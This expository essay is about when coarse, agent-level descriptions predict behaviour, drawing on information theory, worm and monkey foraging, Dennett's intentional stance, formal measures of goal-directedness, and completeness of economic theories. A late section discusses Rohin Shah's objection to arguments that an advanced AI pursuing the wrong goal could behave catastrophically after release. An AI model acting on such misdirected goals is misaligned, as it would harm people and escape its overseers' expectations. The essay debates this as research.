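# Levels of abstraction in models of agents: when a high-level description keeps or loses predictive power

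## One agent, several descriptions

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a person or a company. Scientists can describe the same agent in more or less detail, and the amount of detail they keep determines the description's level of abstraction. A neuroscientist may model an animal cell by cell, while a behavioural ecologist may treat it as a forager that wants food and has some idea of where to look. The ecologist leaves out nearly everything the neuroscientist measures, and can still predict much of what the animal does. People who study levels of abstraction want to know why this works and when it stops working. Much of their vocabulary comes from information theory, the mathematical study of information and uncertainty, which Shannon founded in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

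### A worm described three ways

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is one millimetre long, eats bacteria and has 302 neurons. Biologists have identified every neuron and mapped the connections between them, so the worm's foraging is convenient to describe at several levels. *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis* (Haley and Chalasani, 2024) reviews what biologists know about how the worm finds food.

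A neuron-level description explains the worm's movement by the activity of particular cells. Sensory neurons called AWC become less active when the worm smells a certain attractive odour. The worm then reverses less often, so it keeps heading towards the source. Further along the circuit, activity in a pair of cells called AVA tracks the start and end of each reversal. A modeller would list the activity of all 302 neurons and try to compute from it what happens at the next moment.

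A second modeller might record only whether the worm is hungry or sated. That alone changes the forecast a good deal. Carbon dioxide, which both bacteria and predators give off, repels a fed worm and attracts a starved one. Well-fed worms rarely leave a patch of good food, and on the most nutritious bacteria they spend most of their time neither moving nor feeding.

*Maximally informative foraging by Caenorhabditis elegans* also describes the worm, but by what it believes and wants. In that model the worm starts with a prior belief, meaning a rough map of how likely food is at each place, and moves in whatever direction should yield the most information about where the food is. Smelling nothing is also evidence, because it makes nearby food less likely. The best path in the model leads first to the most likely spot and then outwards. When experimenters take real worms off food, the worms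 behave similarly, turning often and searching close by for about fifteen minutes before ranging further. A model of this kind is an agent description, which predicts behaviour from beliefs, goals and some standard of rational choice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance.

The finer of two descriptions of the same system is the micro-level, and the coarser is the macro-level. These terms are relative, so neurons are the micro-level for someone who works with hunger and satiety, but the macro-level for a chemist who studies the molecules inside them.

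Coarse-graining is a many-to-one map from micro-level states to macro-level states. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* gives a very small example. Two elements can each be 0 or 1, which makes four micro-level states, and the map sends 00, 01 and 10 to OFF and 11 to ON. The micro-level state determines the macro-level state, but nobody can tell from OFF alone which of the three micro-level states the system was in. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes coarse-graining as grouping states that are equivalent with respect to some property of interest, and shows that such maps can be stacked. One can group all the physical set-ups that run the same sorting procedure, and then group all the procedures that sort a list.

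"Hungry" is hard to fit into this scheme. In mice, a small population of brain cells called AgRP neurons becomes more active the longer the animal goes without food. But these cells fall quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite, and they stay quiet through the meal, so "hungry" can't simply mean "AgRP neurons active". To explain why the mouse goes on eating, *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* proposes that the cells send out a signal that outlasts their firing. If so, a micro-level description has to include this lingering chemistry, as well as which neurons are firing now, to determine whether the mouse is hungry. The same test applies to descriptions of agents. A modeller can write down a belief that forecasts behaviour quite well but corresponds to nothing in the nervous system, and such a description is useful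 without being a coarse-graining of the neurons.

### The observer's summary and the agent's summary

People often confuse the question of how well an observer can predict an agent from a coarse description of it with the question of which coarse description of the world the agent itself forms. Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, separates them by calling the agent's own description "endogenous coarse-graining". Her main example is a society of macaques. When a monkey judges from a history of fights that another is much stronger, it begins to give that monkey a signal of subordination in peaceful moments. The monkeys themselves summarise the fights in this signal, and in principle they can then forget the individual fights, though Flack adds that nobody yet knows exactly how this works.

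*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) warns against conflating an animal's representations of its surroundings with the surroundings themselves, because the representations usually leave things out. For example, if an experimenter sets out an attractive odour with no food, the worm crawls to it anyway, and loses interest and explores elsewhere only after spending some time there. An observer using the crude rule "worms climb towards attractive odours" predicts the approach correctly, even though the worm's own rule of thumb, that this odour means food, is wrong in this case.

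Still, an answer to one question can help with the other, because predicting behaviour may require knowing what the agent takes to be true. In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* (Shahidi, Franch and colleagues, 2024), two monkeys walked freely between two food boxes. Food became available at each box at a random time after its last reward, and the monkeys could not see when. The researchers recorded dozens of neurons at a time in the prefrontal cortex and decoded from their activity an estimate of how long the monkey had waited and how rewarding the current box had been. These estimates predicted whether the monkey would stay or switch boxes better than the true values did, although the true values were better at predicting whether a press would bring food.

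Two agents can also summarize the same history differently. *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* describes two feeding sites, only one of which is active at a time. The active site gives a reward on some attempts but not others, and after each attempt the active site may change. One kind of forager keeps a running score of rewards and failures, so ten rewards count far more than one. Another kind tracks which site is probably active, and for that purpose one reward is as informative as ten, because a single reward proves that the site was active. The two will leave a failing site at different times after the same sequence of rewards and failures. To predict when an animal will leave, an observer has to find out which summary it uses.

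### What counts as predicting well

Predictive power has two parts, accuracy and range. Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happens under given conditions, and range is the variety of conditions over which they stay close.

To measure accuracy, we need each forecast to be a probability distribution, which lists the possible outcomes with a probability for each, adding up to one. Haley and Chalasani report that worms on the standard laboratory bacteria typically spend 80% of their time "dwelling" (moving slowly back and forth) and 20% "roaming", so the distribution for a random moment is 0.8 and 0.2. Log loss is −log₂ of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome, measured in bits, and lower is better. The loss for this forecast is 0.32 bits if the worm dwells and 2.32 bits if it roams. A forecaster who was certain and wrong has an infinite loss.

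Entropy is the average log loss of a forecaster who uses the true distribution, and therefore the lowest average anyone can reach without further information. It is 0.72 bits for the worm that dwells or roams. The Encyclopedia of Communication Theory gives the entropy of equally likely outcomes as 1 bit for two outcomes, 2 bits for four and 3 bits for eight.

The mutual information between two variables is the average number of bits by which knowing one lowers the loss of the best possible forecast of the other. Suppose food is at a certain spot half the time, and the presence or absence of an odour correctly indicates four times in five whether it is there. The best forecast of food has an average loss of 1 bit if the odour is ignored and 0.72 bits if it is used, so the mutual information between odour and food is 0.28 bits.

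An informative fact can become useless once another fact is known. A distant patch of bacteria affects the worm only through the odour that reaches its head. Once an observer has measured that odour, checking whether the bacteria are there does not help predict which way the worm will crawl. Food and crawling direction are conditionally independent given the odour, meaning that their mutual information is zero once the odour is known.

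Food, odour and crawling direction, in that order, form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each variable bears on later ones only through those in between. When the variables describe one system at successive moments, the most convenient definition is the one in Xie's lecture notes on information theory, that past and future are conditionally independent given the present. A counter in a simple board game fits this definition because its next square depends only on its current square and the dice. A worm described only as "off food" does not fit it, because the worm turns less often the longer it has gone without finding food. An observer who knows the time since its last meal will therefore predict its turning better than one who knows only that it is off food.

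A description's accuracy in one setting is weak evidence that it will hold in others. "Worms avoid carbon dioxide" is a good rule for fed worms, but starved worms move towards it. The rule that worms climb towards odours gives no prediction on a plate without an odour gradient. In physics, one can calculate such a limit for temperature, which summarises the motion of many particles. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, notes that the relative fluctuation in temperature is about 1/√N for N particles. This is 0.1% for a million particles and 10% for a hundred, where temperature starts to lose its use as a description.

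The hardest test of range is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside rather than just observing its value. AgRP neurons are quiet during meals, so someone who had only watched mice eat might expect that activating these neurons would make a mouse eat less. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* reports an experiment in which four mice drank liquid food until they stopped on their own. When the researchers then activated the neurons with light, the mice licked for food markedly more than they had just before. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* summarizes similar findings from the wider literature, in which activating these neurons makes sated mice eat, and adult mice that lose them starve to death within days. A forecast based on the observed pattern would therefore have been wrong about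 the experiment, even though it was accurate for undisturbed meals.

### The data-processing inequality

At any level of description, a function of a state cannot carry more information about anything than the state does. This is called the data-processing inequality.

The proof is short. Let Y be the worm's complete micro-level state, let Z be "hungry" or "sated", worked out from Y, and let X be whatever one wants to forecast, say the worm's next move. X, Y and Z form a Markov chain, and Venkataramanan (2015), in *Data Processing, Fano’s Inequality, Channel Coding Converse*, gives a function of this kind as a typical way for one to arise. Write I(X;Y) for the mutual information between X and Y, and I(X;Y|Z) for what Y adds about X once Z is known. One can count the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X by starting from either of them:

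I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Someone who knows Y already knows Z, so the second term on the left is zero. The second term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore, I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y).

The leftover term, I(X;Y|Z), measures exactly how much information about X the coarse description loses, which is the number of bits the micro-level would add for an observer who already has the macro-level. This loss can be zero. In the task with two feeding sites, a forager that understands the rules can forget everything that happened before the most recent reward and still predict the location of the next food just as well. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) uses the same quantity with X replaced by the macro-level's own future, and interprets it as a flow of information from the micro-level to the macro-level.

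So a coarse description can at best predict as well as a fine one, which seems at odds with how well coarse descriptions do in practice. Flack writes that temperature predicts a system's future better than a measurement of one particle's speed. She is right, and this is consistent with the inequality because temperature summarises all the particles, while the speed measurement covers only one. Her other argument is harder to reconcile with it: averaging removes noise, so from a functional point of view an animal gains information by discarding detail. The macaque recordings partly support this. Shahidi and colleagues reduced the activity of all the recorded neurons to ten numbers, which predicted the monkeys' next choices as well as the full recording did. They suggest that the summary drops variation unrelated to the choice, which would otherwise mislead a statistical model fitted to limited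 data. They tested only one type of reward schedule and leave open whether the result holds for others.

The data processing inequality applies to an ideal forecaster who already knows exactly how states and outcomes are related. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* starts from the observation that engineers routinely process a signal before giving it to a neural network, even though this cannot help an optimal classifier. An observer who must learn the relation from a limited number of examples may well do better with a ten-number summary than with the whole recording.

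That explains why discarding detail need not hurt, and why it sometimes helps, but not which detail to discard. One could sort the worm's micro-level states by whether an odd or even number of its neurons are active. This many-to-one map leaves two macro-level states, just as "hungry" and "sated" do, but nobody would expect it to predict whether the worm will stay on a patch of food. If every coarse-graining can only lose detail, what makes some of them good?

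## Treating a system as an agent in order to predict it

Daniel Dennett proposed that a description in terms of beliefs and goals is good if it predicts behaviour unusually well for how simple it is. Much later work builds on this criterion. He reached it by comparing three ways of predicting what a system will do, which he called stances.

### The three stances

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. This is the natural way to predict the path of a rock sliding down a slope, and in principle it would work for anything, including people. Someone who takes the design stance ignores what the system is made of and assumes it will work as its designer intended. Most people treat computers this way and think about the hardware only when something goes wrong. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system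 as a rational agent.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's main chapter on the subject, describes how to predict a system's behavior by treating it as an agent. The observer treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett suggests assuming that the system believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. If some friends are talking in a pub while a football match is on television, an observer who knows that one of them doesn't care about football should expect her to remember the conversation better than the score. The rule leaves out false beliefs, and nobody remembers everything that matters to them, so Dennett starts from perfect rationality and revises downward.

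One can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat by saying that it "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer. Dennett holds that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts, although most people feel that a thermostat does not really believe anything. He grants that a thermostat's beliefs are minimal. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it had a different sensor and output, so nothing inside it makes its beliefs about temperature. If it had more ways to sense and act, those connections would be harder to swap without rebuilding the whole device, and fewer interpretations would fit. Dennett sees no point between thermostats and people at which real belief begins.

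### Real patterns

Dennett imagines Martians who can predict human society particle by particle, and so have no need to think of people as having beliefs and desires. He holds that they would still be missing something, because the patterns people call beliefs and desires exist in human behaviour whether or not a given observer needs them. His essay "Real Patterns" (1991) proposes that a pattern is real if predicting from it takes less work than predicting from the full description.

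His example is John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. Those rules are the complete physics of this world. One arrangement of five live cells, the glider, reappears every four steps in its original shape, one cell further along a diagonal.

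A grid of 100 by 100 cells is empty except for one glider near a corner. Listing every cell takes 10,000 bits, while describing the glider's position, direction and phase in its cycle takes about 17. To find where the glider will be after 200 steps, an observer who works cell by cell has to make two million cell updates. An observer who knows that a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps can divide 200 by 4 and look 50 cells along the diagonal. Both get the right answer. The glider description never predicts better than the full list of cells, which is consistent with the data-processing inequality, so its only advantage is that it takes less memory and computation.

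A description in terms of gliders is also not enough on its own to predict what happens when a glider hits another object. The outcome depends on the exact position and phase of both objects, so the observer has to go back to tracking individual cells or learn a separate rule for each kind of collision.

People have built much larger things in Life, including a Turing machine, a simple general-purpose computer. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* uses the Turing machine as an analogy for beliefs. Someone who doesn't know what a Turing machine is will see only flickering cells in the grid, but the machine is there regardless of who is looking.

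### Every behaviour is optimal for something

A common objection to the intentional stance is that it is too easy to apply. Economists and computer scientists represent a goal by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and they call an action optimal if no other action has a higher expected utility. Any behaviour is optimal under some utility function. The simplest such function assigns zero to every outcome, so all actions have the same expected utility.

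Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, trace this result to early work by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng on inferring goals from behaviour. They add that one can credit a broken thermostat stuck at 20° with the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. If everything pursues a goal in this sense, saying that a worm pursues one does not distinguish it from a rock.

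A second trivial utility function assigns one to exactly what the system did and zero to everything else. Suppose a working thermostat has made ten decisions to switch the heating on or off. The zero function gives no reason to expect one decision over another, so the forecast is even odds each time and the total log loss is 10 bits. The second function has no loss, but writing it down means copying out the ten decisions, which also takes 10 bits. Neither function helps predict the decisions, whereas the goal "keep the room near 20°" is short and, given the room's temperature, gets most of them right.

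So an observer can always find a goal, but not always one that is both short and predictive. Two research groups have turned this into a formal test.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system that receives inputs x and produces outputs y. A device hypothesis maps inputs straight to outputs, as in "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating". An agent hypothesis names a goal and works out which outputs would serve it. Every hypothesis gives the observed outputs some probability. Let D be the average of these probabilities over all device hypotheses, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and let A be the same average over all agent hypotheses. An observer who starts with even odds then gets, by Bayes' rule:

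P(agent | x, y) = A / (A + D)

In the general version of the theory, a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to write down has a prior weight of 2^−ℓ. Multiplying this weight by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the outputs, then taking −log₂ of the product, gives ℓ plus the log loss. The hypothesis with the smallest sum has the highest posterior probability. A utility function tailored to the behaviour has no advantage, because it is as long as the behaviour it is meant to explain.

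Orseau and colleagues apply this informally to some of Dennett's examples. Explaining a falling stone as "wanting to reach the ground" would also require explaining why it falls in a parabola, so Newton's laws are the shorter account. The thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally long. A neural network that plays Go well is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win" is a much shorter description.

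A difficulty with the general version is that a device hypothesis can be any program, including one that contains a goal and a planner. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the fixed number of bits needed to write the planner. One proposed remedy is to penalize programs for their running time as well, which makes such device descriptions much less attractive.

They tested a simpler version on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, around which they moved a triangle along paths of their choosing. There were four possible goals, one per balloon, and they allowed for agents that make mistakes. A device was a table giving the next move for each combination of the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle. The observer has to learn this table. The first time a combination comes up, each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4. If the same move follows the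 next time, its probability was 2/5 by then, and after that 3/6. The results, converted to bits, include:

| Path of the triangle | Loss as device | Loss as agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | 99.9% |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 | over 99.9% |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93.0 | 43.7 | over 99.9% |
| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 | 8% |

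The method classified paths that ran in circles or followed the walls as devices. Most people would say the same, but Orseau and colleagues did not compare their results with human judgements, and they tested only a few handpicked paths.

Two of the rows show how much the result depends on the hypotheses one allows. For the triangle that changed direction, the agent figure of 43.7 bits comes from a model in which agents may switch goals partway. With a single fixed goal, the loss is 132.9 bits, and the same path would have counted as the work of a device. The random path gets a 92% probability of being a device, but both kinds of hypothesis predicted it worse than giving all four moves equal odds every time, which would have a loss of 200 bits. The test only compares the two descriptions, so a high probability for one doesn't show that it predicts well.

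### How far a goal beats chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much treating a system as an agent improves predictions of its actions. They count the bits by which the best goal-based forecast beats one that gives all actions equal odds.

To calculate it, one first picks a utility function U. An agent with this goal could be more or less competent, so one builds a forecast for every level of competence, each as random as possible given how well the agent does. For a single decision in situation s, the forecast gives action a a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of a in s). When β is zero the agent acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. Write p_β for this forecast and n for the number of available actions. The goal-directedness of the system with respect to U is

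G = max over β of the average of Σ [log₂ p_β(action | situation) − log₂(1/n)]

where the sum runs over the system's decisions and the average is over what it really does. With several decisions in a row, the forecast also takes into account what each action makes possible later.

MacDermott and colleagues' first example is a mouse that can see cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the best β is the natural logarithm of 2, which gives a forecast of 80%. This forecast has a loss of 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. (They use natural logarithms and give this as 0.19.) A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative and its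 movements are just as predictable from where the cheese is.

The zero function now scores zero, since every value of β gives the same forecast as guessing. The tailored function is harder to exclude. If U can depend on the actions themselves, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the user restrict U to other variables, such as whether the mouse ends up with the cheese. The score then depends heavily on which variables the user chooses, and a system that pursues something the user didn't think to include will look aimless.

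Two small experiments used a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The experiments computed one score for the true reward function and another for the best utility function that a neural network could find, both in units of 1.44 bits. One experiment replaced some of a good agent's moves with random ones. The score for the utility function found by the network fell from 26.1 with 10% random moves to 2.9 with 50% and 0.09 with 90%.

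The other experiment made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward function fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. When many ways of behaving lead to success, success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The neural network's score stayed between 32 and 36 in every case, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and the network could learn a narrower goal that fitted this behaviour. With one square, the network's score of 34.3 was below the true function's 37.8, probably because the search for the best function guarantees only a lower bound.

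### The observer's part

Both tests require the observer to make choices before calculating anything. Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable. They take four conditions for agency from the philosophical literature and claim that each depends on a frame of reference, meaning a prior commitment that the system does not determine.

An agent needs a boundary, but when a person feels their way with a stick, one can count the stick as part of the agent or not. An agent must be the source of its own actions, and whether it is depends on which variables one puts in the causal model. It must have a goal, but any behavior maximizes a function that is zero everywhere, so one needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. It must also adapt to its inputs, and whether a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs does so depends on whether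 a change of output is enough or the rule itself must change.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the point about variables with an earlier method by Kenton and colleagues, which detects agents in causal models but requires the user to label some variables as "mechanisms" first. In the mouse and cheese example, the method finds an agent in the version with these labels but not in the version without them, although the two are essentially the same model.

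Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical and offer no formal proof. They argue more convincingly that observers must choose a frame than that the choice is arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two people who agree on the frame can measure it and find that one of them is wrong. Similarly, once an observer has fixed the boundary, the variables and the permitted goals, how well the agent description predicts is a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest predictive power as a possible principle for choosing between frames.

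Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, goes further in this direction and treats calling something an agent as a form of compression that scientists choose for its predictive power. His main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. A control theorist would model each tube of the organism as a feedback loop:

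dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the density of material in tube i, ρᵢ* is a set point that depends on nearby nutrients, and the sum runs over neighbouring tubes. The first term moves the density towards its set point, and the second evens out differences between neighbours. The model has no memory beyond the current state, so it predicts that the mould will not get better at mazes with practice. A developmental biologist would describe the same organism as pursuing goals through many semi-independent regions and expect it to adapt to disturbances it has never encountered.

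Hallgren concludes that different models are right in different contexts and for different purposes. That seems too permissive when models disagree about the same experiment. If one predicts that the mould will improve with practice and another predicts that it won't, the result will give one of them a higher log loss. His paper is a taxonomy of what scientists already do, and it doesn't score models in this way.

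### Three cases where the agent description breaks

A description can also predict well for a long time and then fail when conditions change. *Reducing Agents* discusses a robot, a game-playing program and a person on a diet, all of which look like agents until someone interferes with them in a particular way.

The writer Scott Alexander describes a robot that drives forward, scans the scene with a camera, and fires a laser at anything whose blue value in the image passes a threshold. An onlooker would soon conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue. Then someone fits a colour-inverting lens that makes yellow objects register as blue. The robot neither prevents this nor corrects for it, and starts shooting at yellow things. An agent that wanted less blue in the world would have protected its camera, so the agent description gives the wrong prediction, while the robot's short program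 gives the right one with or without the lens.

One could keep the agent description by adding that the robot now falsely believes yellow things are blue. Adding a false belief works well for some systems. The worm that crawls towards an odour with no food behind it behaves as if it had a false belief, and it loses interest after a while, as one would expect of an animal that learns from evidence. The robot never changes its behaviour, so one has to add that it cannot learn, does not care about its camera, and so on. *Reducing Agents* calls the result a "Dumb Agent" model and advises against it. The advice is sound by the standards of Orseau and colleagues, because each addition lengthens the description and the robot's program was short to begin with.

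The second system is a robot that has won 37 games of Connect 4 in a row. Its code contains an explicit goal, and it chooses moves by searching through possible replies for the one with the best guaranteed result. If we treat the robot as an agent that wants to win, we would predict that it will wait if its opponent covers the top of the board for a few seconds just as it is about to drop its piece. Instead, the robot lets go of the piece and carries on as if it had moved. The source code, together with some knowledge of the arm and the board, does predict this blunder. So even an explicit goal in the code does not guarantee that the agent description will predict behavior correctly in situations that the code does not represent.

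*Reducing Agents* concludes that any agent model simpler than the source code will fail in some context. Strictly, this holds only if no shorter program behaves the same way, and much real code is longer than it needs to be. As the essay acknowledges, the failures also matter less if one knows where they occur and can avoid them. In an ordinary game, an opponent who assumes that the robot wants to win can predict, without running any search, that it will block three in a row.

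The third case, humans, is less tidy because people have no source code to consult. Someone who knows about natural selection might predict that humans will do whatever spreads their genes. *Reducing Agents* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that nobody with that aim would eat a cookie unless they were starving. He describes organisms as "adaptation-executors, not fitness-maximizers", meaning that they carry out tendencies that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those tendencies still help. A taste for sugar and fat was useful when both were scarce. This agent description fails once food is cheap and plentiful, and a list of evolved tendencies replaces it.

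In a thought experiment of Alexander's, the goal "eat cookies" predicts his behavior only while a cookie is in view. He imagines being on a diet with a cookie in front of him and feeling an urge to eat it. If there were no cookie in sight, only a button that would teleport one into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press it. He would happily press another button that removed the urge. If someone took the cookie away and distracted him, he wouldn't be upset later to have eaten one fewer. He seems to be reacting to a cue, which is closer to the tables that Orseau and colleagues use for devices than to a goal. This is one person's report about imaginary buttons, so it is much weaker evidence than data on people's real choices.

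### Do the predictions extend to new conditions?

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, accepts the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by "agent", but objects that it cannot support some of the conclusions people want to draw from it. People who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe typically claim that a system will behave in a new and harmful way after its release because it is an agent with the wrong goal. But if "agent" only means that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system, the evidence for calling it one comes from conditions that people have already observed, none of which included a catastrophe. That evidence does not by itself show that the predictions would stay reliable in conditions that did include one. Shah thinks the argument needs other support, such as evidence about how the system works inside, what kinds of solution its training favours,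 or how measured trends are developing.

The objection applies to any agent, and Dennett accepted part of it. He noted that the design stance cannot predict what a computer does when submerged in liquid helium, and that the intentional stance has similar limits. MacDermott and colleagues say the same of their measure, which describes behaviour only in the conditions where it was recorded. If the cheese always lies next to a lamp, "it wants the cheese" and "it wants to be near the lamp" predict the mouse's behaviour equally well and get the same score. Their predictions differ only when someone moves the lamp.

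One reply is to count a system as an agent only if the agent description also predicts its behaviour well in new conditions. To find such a description, an observer will want one that matches the process producing the behaviour, and will therefore need assumptions about the system's internal workings. On this view, Shah's extra evidence supplements the intentional stance rather than replacing it. Someone who replies this way keeps the definition of an agent but accepts Shah's main point, because it is the added assumptions that justify the forecast about new conditions.

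According to Dennett, treating a system as an agent helps predict its behavior because evolution shaped people to believe and want roughly what they ought to, and engineers do something similar for thermostats. This gives some reason to expect the predictions to hold in new conditions, but mainly in those similar to the conditions that shaped the system.

Dennett had no doubt that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour, but he thought the further claim that matching patterns inside the brain produce them might turn out to be false. If that further claim is true of a system, there is a better reason to trust the agent description in new conditions, although the Connect 4 robot shows that an internal goal is not enough by itself. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers could investigate by reverse-engineering the system to find out which variables its goal concerns, or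 by changing its surroundings to see which goal still predicts what it does.

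## How well coarse models predict people

Economists usually predict people's choices with expected utility theory, which represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities and its goals as utilities. Researchers have collected a great many choices between gambles to test this theory and its rivals, so they can measure fairly precisely how well each predicts.

An error rate is hard to interpret on its own. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* that 55% accuracy would be strikingly good for predicting the direction of share prices but very poor for predicting the movement of the Earth. A forecast can fail because the theory is wrong or because the available information doesn't determine the outcome.

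### Completeness

In the later version of their paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2021), they separate these two causes with a measure they call completeness:

completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best)

E_naive is the error of a crude baseline, such as guessing at random. E_theory is the error of the theory after fitting its parameters, and E_best is the lowest error any predictor could achieve from the same inputs. Researchers estimate all three on data not used for fitting. A theory scores 0 if it does no better than the baseline and 1 if no predictor could do better with those inputs.

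One of their examples can be recast as a bank offering loans in two towns. Each offer may have a low interest rate, a long term, both or neither, and the four kinds are equally common.

| Offer | Share accepting, town A | Share accepting, town B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Long term only | 50% | 10% |
| Low rate only | 50% | 90% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a theory holds that customers simply count the attractive features, so it predicts 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%. Its average squared error is 0.125 in both towns, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. In town A, no forecast based on these two features does better than the theory, so it is 100% complete. In town B, a forecaster who knows that customers care mostly about the rate can reduce the error to 0.045. The theory's completeness there is (0.25 − 0.125) / (0.25 − 0.045), or 61%.

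For risky choice, Fudenberg and colleagues used 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich. Each student looked at the same 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes, and stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to the lottery. The theory was cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. It keeps the general form of expected utility but treats gains and losses differently and replaces each probability p with a weight:

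w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The fitted values were about 0.9 for δ and 0.5 for γ, and the value of a gain z was z^0.8. With these numbers, the theory predicts that people will value a 10% chance of 100 francs at about 16 francs and a 90% chance at about 67. The lotteries pay 10 and 90 francs on average, so people overvalue the 10% chance and undervalue the 90% chance.

The baseline, which assumes that people value a lottery at its average payout, had a squared error of 103.81. Prospect theory's was 68.43, which means it typically missed by about 8 francs. To estimate the best possible error, Fudenberg and colleagues made a lookup table that predicts the average answer other students gave for each lottery. The table still had an error of 65.58 because students disagree about the same lottery. Prospect theory is therefore 92% complete on these data, meaning that it achieves 92% of the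 table's reduction in error from the baseline.

Expected utility theory scored only 11% in the 2019 version. That figure is somewhat unfair, because the formula predicted the lottery's utility without converting it back into money. But the later version reports that prospect theory's score hardly changes when a risk-averse form of expected utility replaces the baseline, which suggests that expected utility does poorly even with the right formula.

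The 92% holds only for a forecaster who knows the prizes and probabilities but nothing about the person. In a further test, Fudenberg and colleagues sorted students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, and predicted some of the students' answers to the other 45. The best achievable error fell to 55.45. Against that benchmark, a single version of prospect theory for everyone would be only about 73% complete, though this comparison is rough because the two errors come from different test sets. Fitting prospect theory to each group separately raised its completeness to 96%. So the form of the theory was adequate, but the single version left out differences between people.

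### First moves in games

Completeness also depends on which situations researchers test. Fudenberg and colleagues applied it to people playing a game for the first time. Two players each picked one of three actions, with the payoffs shown in a table. Their theory, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, assumes that some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play (the action with the highest average payoff), and more sophisticated players reply to a mixture of the less sophisticated ones. In every game, the model's most likely move was the best reply to random play.

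| Games | Error of theory | Best achievable error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action is always worse than another | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| The outcome with the highest joint payoff needs a move the theory rules out | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| One action is much the best against random play | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |

Error here means the share of predictions that are wrong, which is about 0.66 for guessing. The theory is wrong less often in the second set of games than in the first, but it captures the same share of what is predictable. In a larger study, *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games. A neural network predicted the decisions more accurately than the leading theories did, which also suggests that the theories in this field are incomplete.

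In a third test, people tried to write down random-looking sequences of eight coin flips, and the task was to predict the last flip from the first seven. The better of two theories, both of which assume that people avoid long runs, achieved 14% of the possible improvement in prediction. A lookup table that used only the number of heads so far achieved 59%, even though it groups the 128 possible sequences into just eight classes and has no account of what people believe about randomness.

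### Fitting too much

A theory can also score high by being flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour. The lookup table would be 100% complete whatever people did, so it rules nothing out. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) argue that a good fit is weak evidence for a theory that could approximate most patterns of behaviour. They therefore also measure a theory's "restrictiveness" by fitting it to made-up data and checking how badly it does. A good theory fits real behaviour well and most made-up behaviour badly. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) finds that these two aims tend to conflict.

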